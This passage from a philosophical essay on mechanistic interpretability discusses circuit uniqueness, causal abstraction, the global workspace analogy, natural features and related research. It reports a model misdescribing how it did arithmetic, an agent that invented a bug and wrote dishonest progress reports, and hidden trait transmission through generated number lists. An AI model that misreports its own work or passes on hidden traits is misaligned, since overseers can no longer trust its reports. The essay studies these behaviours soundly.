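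They distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful to a model. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's. If the explanation implies activations sᵢ at layer i, and the model's actual activations are xᵢ, then sᵢ should be close to xᵢ at every layer for all the inputs under study. The lookup table is behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful to the calculator that multiplies.

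This definition is useful because an explanation can fail to meet it. By this definition alone, however, a complete copy of the network would count as a perfect explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want an explanation to compress the facts in a way that helps people understand them, which rules out the copy. They accept that the best explanation will then depend on what the reader already knows and wants to do. Someone who wants to steer a model may need less precision than someone who has to guarantee that it is safe.

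Saying that a network contains an explanation is a little odd. A nerve cell contains sodium channels, but the explanation of its pulse is in textbooks. Likewise, a network contains a mechanism, and an explanation is what somebody says about it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could accept this and keep most of their argument, since their main point is that the network contains something researchers can be right or wrong about. They also argue that a network has only one ur-explanation, and this claim is harder to reconcile with what happens when researchers look for it.

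### Forty-five thousand explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough to test a huge number of possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

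The researchers ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 of them gave perfect answers. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logical operation such as "and" or "or". They found about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for places in the network where each might be. They found 159 places that scored perfectly when tested by intervention, including at least one for each algorithm.

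Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when each hidden layer grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off at about four tasks.

Part of the problem is how the researchers tested the circuits. If a circuit still works after they delete everything else, the network could have used it, but the intact network may do something else. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter test that would also require researchers to justify leaving out the other parts. But this doesn't address the 159 results that came from interventions on the whole network. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help much either, because a circuit with one fewer neuron than its rival isn't necessarily the one the network uses.

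Méloux and colleagues discuss another possible reply, that we don't need a unique explanation as long as the ones we have let us predict and control the network. They liken this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. The comparison is too generous, because physicists can translate one version into the other, whereas two explanations that locate an algorithm in different neurons may imply that an engineer should change different neurons.

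### Mappings without limits

The test by intervention comes from the theory of causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, to keep researchers from telling "just-so" stories about their models.

Geiger and colleagues give a small example. A network receives four inputs and must output "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches, and "false" otherwise. One of its neurons holds x₁ − x₂ and another holds x₂ − x₁, with any negative value replaced by zero, so both neurons are at zero only if the first two inputs match. If the network uses these two neurons to determine whether the first two inputs match, then copying their values from a run where those inputs match into a run where they don't should make the network respond as if they did. Researchers repeat this for many pairs of runs and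 count how often the network gives the output that the algorithm implies.

In bigger networks, the answer to such a question may be spread over thousands of neurons, so researchers search for a mapping that converts the activations into the algorithm's variables. They usually consider only linear mappings, which amount to rotating the space of activations, although the theory does not require the mapping to be linear.

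Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test is uninformative without such a limit, because under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm for a task maps perfectly onto any network that can do the task. One assumption is that no layer loses information about the input. Roughly speaking, a complicated enough mapping can then recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do next, and set activations that make the network do it. The mapping can thus contain the whole algorithm, much as David Lewis's predicate F made any theory look simple by containing the theory in its definition.

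They also tried this on the sentences about who gave what to whom. Their algorithm first works out which of the two people is doing the giving, and then names the other. With a flexible mapping, it passed 100 per cent of the tests even on language models with random parameters, which had learned nothing and couldn't do the task. A linear mapping came close to a perfect score only when the model was fully trained.

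As training went on, simpler and simpler mappings were enough, which suggests that the model was learning something like the algorithm. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be. They also point out that their theorem proves only that a perfect mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited set of examples or that a learned mapping would work on new ones.

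Geiger and colleagues base their reply on this gap. They are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that maps onto it, but they use generalisation and prediction to judge which implementations are good explanations. If a mapping fitted to sentences about Juana and Kristi also gives correct results for new names and new kinds of sentence, researchers have a reason to take it seriously.

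This reply is sensible, but it means that "the network implements this algorithm" is almost uninformative until someone adds how complex the mapping is and where it has been tested. It also means that we judge explanations of a network largely by how well they predict its behavior, which Hempel would have found natural. But these predictions are about the effects of interventions inside the network, so a surrogate that only copies the outputs still fails as an explanation.

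### Different circuits, same computation

Méloux and colleagues worked with toy networks, and they admit that large language models may behave differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested five language models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters on a copying task. After reading "A B C D" and later "A B C", the model should continue with "D". The researchers used common words in some trials and rare words in others, and used an automatic method to find a circuit for each condition. Repeating this gave them 75 circuits.

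The circuits for common and rare words looked different, but connections that appeared only in the circuit for one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared was enough for at least 99 per cent of their performance. Repeating the search under the same conditions also produced different circuits that did the same job. Many researchers would have taken the difference between the circuits for common and rare words as evidence of two mechanisms. The method did detect the difference in small networks that the researchers had built to use two mechanisms.

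So having many circuits doesn't always mean having many rival explanations. The search has to choose which of several interchangeable connections to keep, and small accidents can change that choice. Two circuits may therefore differ in minor connections and still agree on the main ones. The result covers one simple task in detail and another more briefly, and it doesn't rule out differences inside the components. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports more mixed results for groups of neurons in language models answering ordinary questions. Alternative groups were common when the model had low confidence in its answer and less common when it had high confidence.

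Some philosophers think researchers should stop expecting a single answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) criticises the search for the "One True Decomposition" of a network. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level, and Williams and colleagues recommend the same attitude to networks. This is good advice about levels of detail, since an account of the heart and an account of its cells can both be true. But it doesn't answer Méloux and colleagues, who compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level. Incompatible explanations at one level, such as two conflicting accounts of which heart valve opens first, can't both be true.

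### A theory of learning

All of these explanations are about particular networks. Friedman and Kitcher would ask instead for a few principles that apply to many networks. Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that such principles are starting to appear. They call the future theory "learning mechanics" and say it should be to mechanistic interpretability what physics is to biology.

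One of the regularities they list is the "edge of stability". Training is like walking downhill on a landscape whose height is the network's error. Near the bottom of a valley, the height is about λx²/2, where x is the distance from the lowest point and λ measures how sharply the valley curves. The slope is then λx. A step of size η takes us from x to

x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x.

If the step size η times the curvature λ is less than 2, each step ends closer to the bottom of the valley than it began. If the product is more than 2, each step overshoots by more than the last, so training can't settle in a valley whose curvature is greater than 2/η.

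In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when each training step uses all the data, the curvature typically rises to about this limit, 2/η, and then stays close to it. With a step size η of 0.01 it levels off near 200, and with 0.02 near 100. The same short formula holds for networks with different designs and tasks, which had seemed to have little in common. The calculation explains why the curvature can't stay far above the limit, but not why it rises to the limit.

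Simon and colleagues compare regularities like this with the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Hooke. The comparison is fair but modest, since Kepler's laws went unexplained until Newton. Their paper sets out what a full theory should do and collects evidence that one is possible. One good reason they give is that researchers can measure every parameter and every step of training. They see the main obstacle as complexity rather than opacity.

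If learning mechanics succeeds, it will explain different things from those at issue in the rest of this debate. The gas laws explain the pressure in a container without explaining where any one molecule goes. Similarly, learning mechanics might explain why networks of a certain size reach a certain accuracy without explaining why one of them refused somebody a loan.

### The largest models

Researchers have also applied interpretability methods to commercial language models. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They found one set of features that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school, which is a reasonable way to add but not what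 the model had done.

That result also shows why relying on a model's description of itself is risky. The researchers could correct the model because they had access to its activations. The public doesn't have that access for most commercial models. The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Researchers can use methods like these to show that a feature affects a behaviour on the inputs they have tested. This is causal knowledge, and they can use it to change what the model does. It is much harder to show that the model has no other way of producing the same behaviour. If researchers switch off a feature linked to deception, the deception may stop in every test, but they still won't know whether a backup component would produce it in an untested situation. They also cannot try every circuit, as Méloux and colleagues did for a network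 with six hidden neurons.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that mechanistic interpretability, as they define it, explains models, while people mostly deal with systems. A system may let a model search the web, run programs, keep notes and exchange messages with copies of itself. If several copies together do something none would do alone, a complete account of the network's circuits could leave out the messages that led to it.

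## Do analogy and naturalness carry over to learned models?

Researchers who look inside networks often describe what they find in terms borrowed from the study of brains and living things. We can ask Hesse's questions about these comparisons too: which properties do the two systems share, which do they not share, and which has nobody checked? A good analogy should also suggest experiments, as the comparison of gas molecules to billiard balls led Maxwell to study the viscosity of low-pressure air.

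### A workspace in a language model

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader who can say what a sentence means, but not how her brain turned lines and curves into words. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, offers an explanation of why she can report one but not the other. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel, mostly outside awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors.

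Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it passes a long list of numbers, h, through a series of layers that update it. The researchers measured how a small change to h at a given layer would change the final layer, both at that token and at later ones, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. The average is a matrix J. Multiplying gives

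WJh,

where W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final numbers into a score for every token. The result is roughly a ranking of the words that h disposes the model to say, now or later. Each word has its own direction in the space of possible activations, and the researchers call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space.

The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations, but changing it can have large effects. When the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the J-space, although it is in neither the question nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" there, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps like this gave the expected answer in 70 per cent of trials on 50 such questions.

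In another experiment, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a passage in Spanish. When asked, the model said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as that language's word for "hello". But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. This resembles the difference between what people can think about and what they do automatically.

The table sorts other parts of the comparison in Hesse's way.

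| The workspace in people, according to the theory | The language model | Analogy |
|---|---|---|
| People can report its contents | Exchanging "soccer" for "rugby" changes which sport the model says it thought of | Positive |
| It broadcasts widely | Layers amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones | Positive |
| It holds little at once | Only about six words from a list of unrelated words are present at a time | Positive, but the limits may differ |
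| Loops of activity sustain its contents | Activity passes through the layers once for each token | Negative |
| Its past contents soon fade | The model can look back at its activations for any earlier token | Negative |
| It connects separate specialised modules | Nobody has shown that the model has such modules | Neutral |
| People experience its contents | No agreed test exists | Neutral |

### Testing the workspace analogy

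The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the brain version of the theory, which predicts "ignition", meaning that information enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, noted that Anthropic's first draft had not shown ignition and proposed several tests.

Gurnee and colleagues blended the inputs for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activations changed in proportion to the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, they stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched abruptly as the blend changed.

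The prediction succeeded, but it was a fairly weak test of the analogy. The switch also appeared in the activations as a whole, most of which lie outside the J-space. And the need to choose a next word is an obvious reason for a model to settle on one country, whether or not it has a workspace.

A test that psychologists use to separate deliberate control from habit gave more specific results. The researchers gave the model a passage about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, then asked it to name either the country or a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it mistakenly name France about five times as often when asked for a different country. If the model had simply lost its knowledge of France, it should have done worse at both tasks.

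Gurnee and colleagues also predicted that if a model reasons with representations of what it might say, teaching it what to say about honesty should change what it does even when nobody asks about honesty. They trained a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to reflect on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted its work to ask about them. They then tested it without interruptions, on records of a software agent that had invented a bug and now had to report its progress. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average dishonesty of the reports fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing ethical words from the J-space raised the average to 0.22, but made no difference to a model without the training. This is good evidence that the training worked through the J-space, although the prediction doesn't depend on a comparison with brains.

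Anthropic published outside researchers' invited comments on the work in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a model whose parameters are public. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long wrote the most useful criticism. They find strong evidence that the model has a privileged set of representations, which it can report and reason with. They are less sure that these form a single stream with shared mechanisms, and less sure still that the stream has the structure global workspace theory describes. The method selects directions that affect what the model says later, so it could have collected many unrelated representations that influence the output for different reasons.

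Butlin and colleagues are right to doubt the part of the analogy that would provide the explanation. The experiments with "spider" and "France" would be just as informative if nobody had compared the model with a brain. Duhem could say that the theory suggested a good experiment and that we can now drop it, as Maxwell dropped his wheels.

The comparison is weakest on experience. Dehaene and Naccache expect that a detailed enough explanation of access to information will leave no further problem of experience. Butlin and colleagues point out that scientists developed the theory mainly to distinguish conscious from unconscious states in people. If consciousness also requires something that all people have, such as living cells, comparing human states would not reveal it.

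### Training as development

Other researchers compare the training of a network with the growth of an embryo. The clearest example is a toy model of superposition, which is the storage of more features than a network has dimensions. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in 2022, and Zhongtian Chen and colleagues studied how it develops in 2023. In one version, the network receives six inputs, only one of which is active at a time. It must compress them into two numbers and then restore them. Its output is

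ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where x is the input, W and b are the parameters, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is an arrow in a plane, and there is one arrow for each input.

As training proceeds, the tips of the arrows form regular polygons. In one run they formed a square and later a pentagon, rather as an embryo might grow a new limb. The network's error stayed almost level for long periods and dropped quickly when the shape changed.

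This is much closer to what Thom wanted than Zeeman's model of the dog was. Training does move downhill on the landscape of the network's error, and the polygons are level points on that landscape. But the cusp describes a landscape that changes beneath the system, whereas here the landscape stays the same and the network moves from one level point to another.

Chen and colleagues used a formula from the statistician Sumio Watanabe to predict which polygon best fits a given amount of data. For n examples, each polygon has a cost of about

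nL + λ log n + c,

where L is its average error, λ measures its complexity and c is a constant. The polygon with the lowest cost is the most probable given the data. The pentagon has an L of 0.06874, a λ of 7 and a c of 3.62. The hexagon is more accurate but more complex, with an L of 0.04819, a λ of 8.5 and a c of 6.38.

| Examples | Cost of pentagon | Cost of hexagon |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 64.2 | 69.3 |
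| 601 | 89.7 | 89.7 |
| 1,000 | 120.7 | 113.3 |

The hexagon should therefore overtake the pentagon at about 600 examples, and it did so at almost exactly that point when the researchers sampled networks according to their probability given the data.

This prediction came from statistics, not from the analogy with embryos. It describes changes as the data increase, whereas development is change over time. Chen and colleagues conjecture that every sudden change during training corresponds to a sudden change of the statistical kind. The toy model's results are consistent with this so far, because its complexity rose whenever its error dropped. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues later found distinct stages in a small language model, which learned common pairs of words before it learned to copy longer patterns. Whether the largest models develop in the same way is still unknown, so it belongs to the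 neutral analogy.

Biology led to a successful prediction about neural networks in 2019. Children born with cataracts may never see normally unless surgeons remove the cataracts early. Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto trained image classifiers on blurred pictures before switching to sharp ones. If the blur lasted too long, the networks never fully caught up with those trained only on sharp pictures, even with plenty of further training. Starting with upside-down pictures did no such lasting harm. The similarity is surprising because an embryo grows new cells under the control of genes that evolution has selected, while a network has all its parameters from the start and training only changes their values.

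*The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) draws a pessimistic conclusion from the comparison with biology. Ecologists often have to wait and see how an ecosystem responds to a new species. The essay suggests that very capable AI systems will be similar, so the quickest way to learn what one will do is to run it. A commenter replied that we can't predict the moves of a strong chess program but can predict that it will win. The analogy also fails at an important point, because engineers can rerun a network with one thing changed, as they did when they turned a spider into an ant, and nobody can do that with an ecosystem.

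### Which coordinates are natural?

Even researchers who avoid analogies have to choose which patterns in a network to name. Suppose that an activation consists of two numbers, x and y. We could describe it just as completely by their sum and difference. More generally, if R is any matrix that we can reverse, then

Wh = (WR⁻¹)(Rh).

We can therefore replace the activations h with Rh, adjust the weights W to match, and get the same output. This is Goodman's problem again, because we can define either description in terms of the other.

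Some operations in a network depend on the choice of coordinates. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same activation becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the neurons' own axes are special. But single neurons are still hard to interpret, and the toy model helps explain why, since six features can't each have their own axis in two dimensions.

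Many researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find a large "dictionary" of directions that can describe each activation with only a few entries. Lewis's objection to simplicity applies here too. A dictionary with a separate entry for every possible activation would need only one entry at a time, just as "Everything is F" needs only one predicate. Researchers prevent this by limiting the size of the dictionary, but the limit is their choice. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose showed in 2025 that the dictionary also depends on the random starting point of training. They trained dictionaries of the same size on the same data from different starting points, and in one case only about 30 per cent of the entries matched.

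The J-space has a similar problem, because it contains more directions than dimensions, so the same activation can be built from them in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues have better evidence that the directions themselves are special. They found components called attention heads that copy J-space directions strongly and accurately from one token to another. They then rotated all the directions together, which preserved the angles between them, and looked for heads that copied the rotated set. Even the best heads for the rotated set did much worse.

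In a network, the weights play the role that laws of nature play for Lewis, so a direction can be natural for one network without matching anything natural in the world. This is a weaker kind of naturalness than Lewis wanted, but researchers can test for it.

Words are probably not the best coordinates even for this model. "Dog" and "DOG" may have separate directions, while "sheepdog" may have none, because the directions depend on how engineers divided text into tokens. In some layers, certain sparse autoencoder features were amplified even more than the J-space directions.

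### A readable label

John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, warns that names can make a model look better understood than it is. His example is a causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which makes the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. The labels make the diagram look easy to understand, but the calculations stay the same if we replace each label with a random string of letters. With other labels, the same diagram could describe how the season affects a person's bedroom temperature and how much she exercises, how both affect her sleep, and how her sleep affects her work the next day.

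Wentworth concludes that someone who labels a variable "tree" still has to show that it represents trees, as she would for a neuron. Campbell's invented theory of metals had the reverse fault, since it had a dictionary but its letters stood for nothing in the world.

One reader objected that the title goes too far, because five unlabelled variables are much easier to work out than 5,000, so a small causal diagram is easier to interpret than a large network. That seems right, but it doesn't undermine Wentworth's main point.

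His point matters for the J-space because its contents already look like words. The label "spider" passed a demanding test, because replacing it with "ant" changed the model's answer from eight legs to six. Other labels have less support. When researchers told the model not to think about something, words such as "fail" and "damn" each appeared in its J-space on more than 80 per cent of trials, compared with 30 per cent or fewer before the model's final training as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues do not conclude that the model noticed its failure and was annoyed, because they have not shown that the failure causes the words to appear.

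### Do different models find the same features?

If networks with different designs and training data learned the same features, that would be some reason to think the features exist in the world and not only in the networks. In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that this is happening. They called the idea the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's view that the things we see are shadows of a deeper reality.

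Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models on about a thousand captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, and counted how many matched. Better language models agreed more with the vision models. The best scores were about 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement and chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues said they did not know whether this was weak agreement or strong agreement with some noise.

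They also gave a reason to expect convergence. Some training methods, under idealised conditions, produce representations f for which

f(a) · f(b) = log[P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b))] + constant.

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and the dot product on the left measures how similar their representations are. Two models that learn from the same world should then represent the same things as similar, though their coordinates may differ, because rotating all of a model's representations together leaves the dot products unchanged.

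Later tests have given mixed results. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues learned to translate one text model's representations into another's without matched examples. The similarity between the translations and the real representations reached 0.92, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Such translation would be very hard if the models had not arranged texts in similar ways. In 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to shared content. After they corrected for this, most of the evidence for a shared overall arrangement of pictures and captions disappeared, but items that were close neighbours in one model still tended to be close neighbours in another.

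Even strong agreement would not show that the features are natural in Lewis's sense. People wrote the captions and chose what to photograph, so the models could be converging on the way people divide up the world.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Networks also use patterns that mean nothing to people. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues started with small photographs from ten categories. They altered each one very slightly so that a trained classifier would put it in the wrong category, then labelled it with that category. A photograph of a cat, for example, might be labelled "deer" though a person would still obviously see a cat. They trained a new network only on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. It was right about 44 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

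Everything a person could see in the training pictures pointed to the wrong answer, so the network must have learned from the faint alterations. Since what it learned helped it with ordinary photographs, those photographs must contain similar patterns that are really associated with deer.

Such patterns seem to be less general than fur or antlers. Ang Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that the patterns were of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of a picture. The philosopher Cameron Buckner suggested in 2020 that some of them may be artefacts, like lens flare in a photograph. An artefact can still inform someone who knows its source. Astronomers work out how fast a star is moving from the shift in the colour of its light, although the shift is not a change in the star itself.

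A 2025 experiment suggests that some patterns carry meaning only for closely related networks. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They trained a copy of the original model on the lists, and it then named the owl as its favourite animal much more often. The effect usually disappeared when the two models did not start from the same parameters. A person could not learn to see owls in these numbers, because the connection depends on the parameters of one family of models.

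### Teaching grandmasters

People can learn some unfamiliar patterns. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became far stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from its network and tried to teach them to four leading grandmasters.

When AlphaZero considers a move, it explores several ways the game might continue. The researchers looked for a direction v in its activations that satisfied

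v · z⁺ > v · z⁻,

where z⁺ comes from positions in the continuation AlphaZero preferred and z⁻ from positions in a worse one. This produced many candidates. The researchers kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions. They also looked for concepts that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between people.

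The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated a few of these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions and tried again with new ones. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each round had only a dozen or so positions, so the smallest improvement may have been a single extra success. There was no comparison group that studied other positions, and the players may partly have learned what kind of answer to expect.

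On Toulmin's view, unfamiliar concepts can become natural as what people take for granted changes. This has happened in chess. In the 1920s, Aron Nimzowitsch and Richard Réti surprised their opponents by letting them occupy the centre with pawns and then attacking it from a distance. Players now learn this early and see no need to ask why anyone would do it. But Nimzowitsch also explained in a famous book when and why such ideas work. Schut and colleagues taught their concepts through examples, so a grandmaster could learn to find the right moves without being able to say what the positions had in common.
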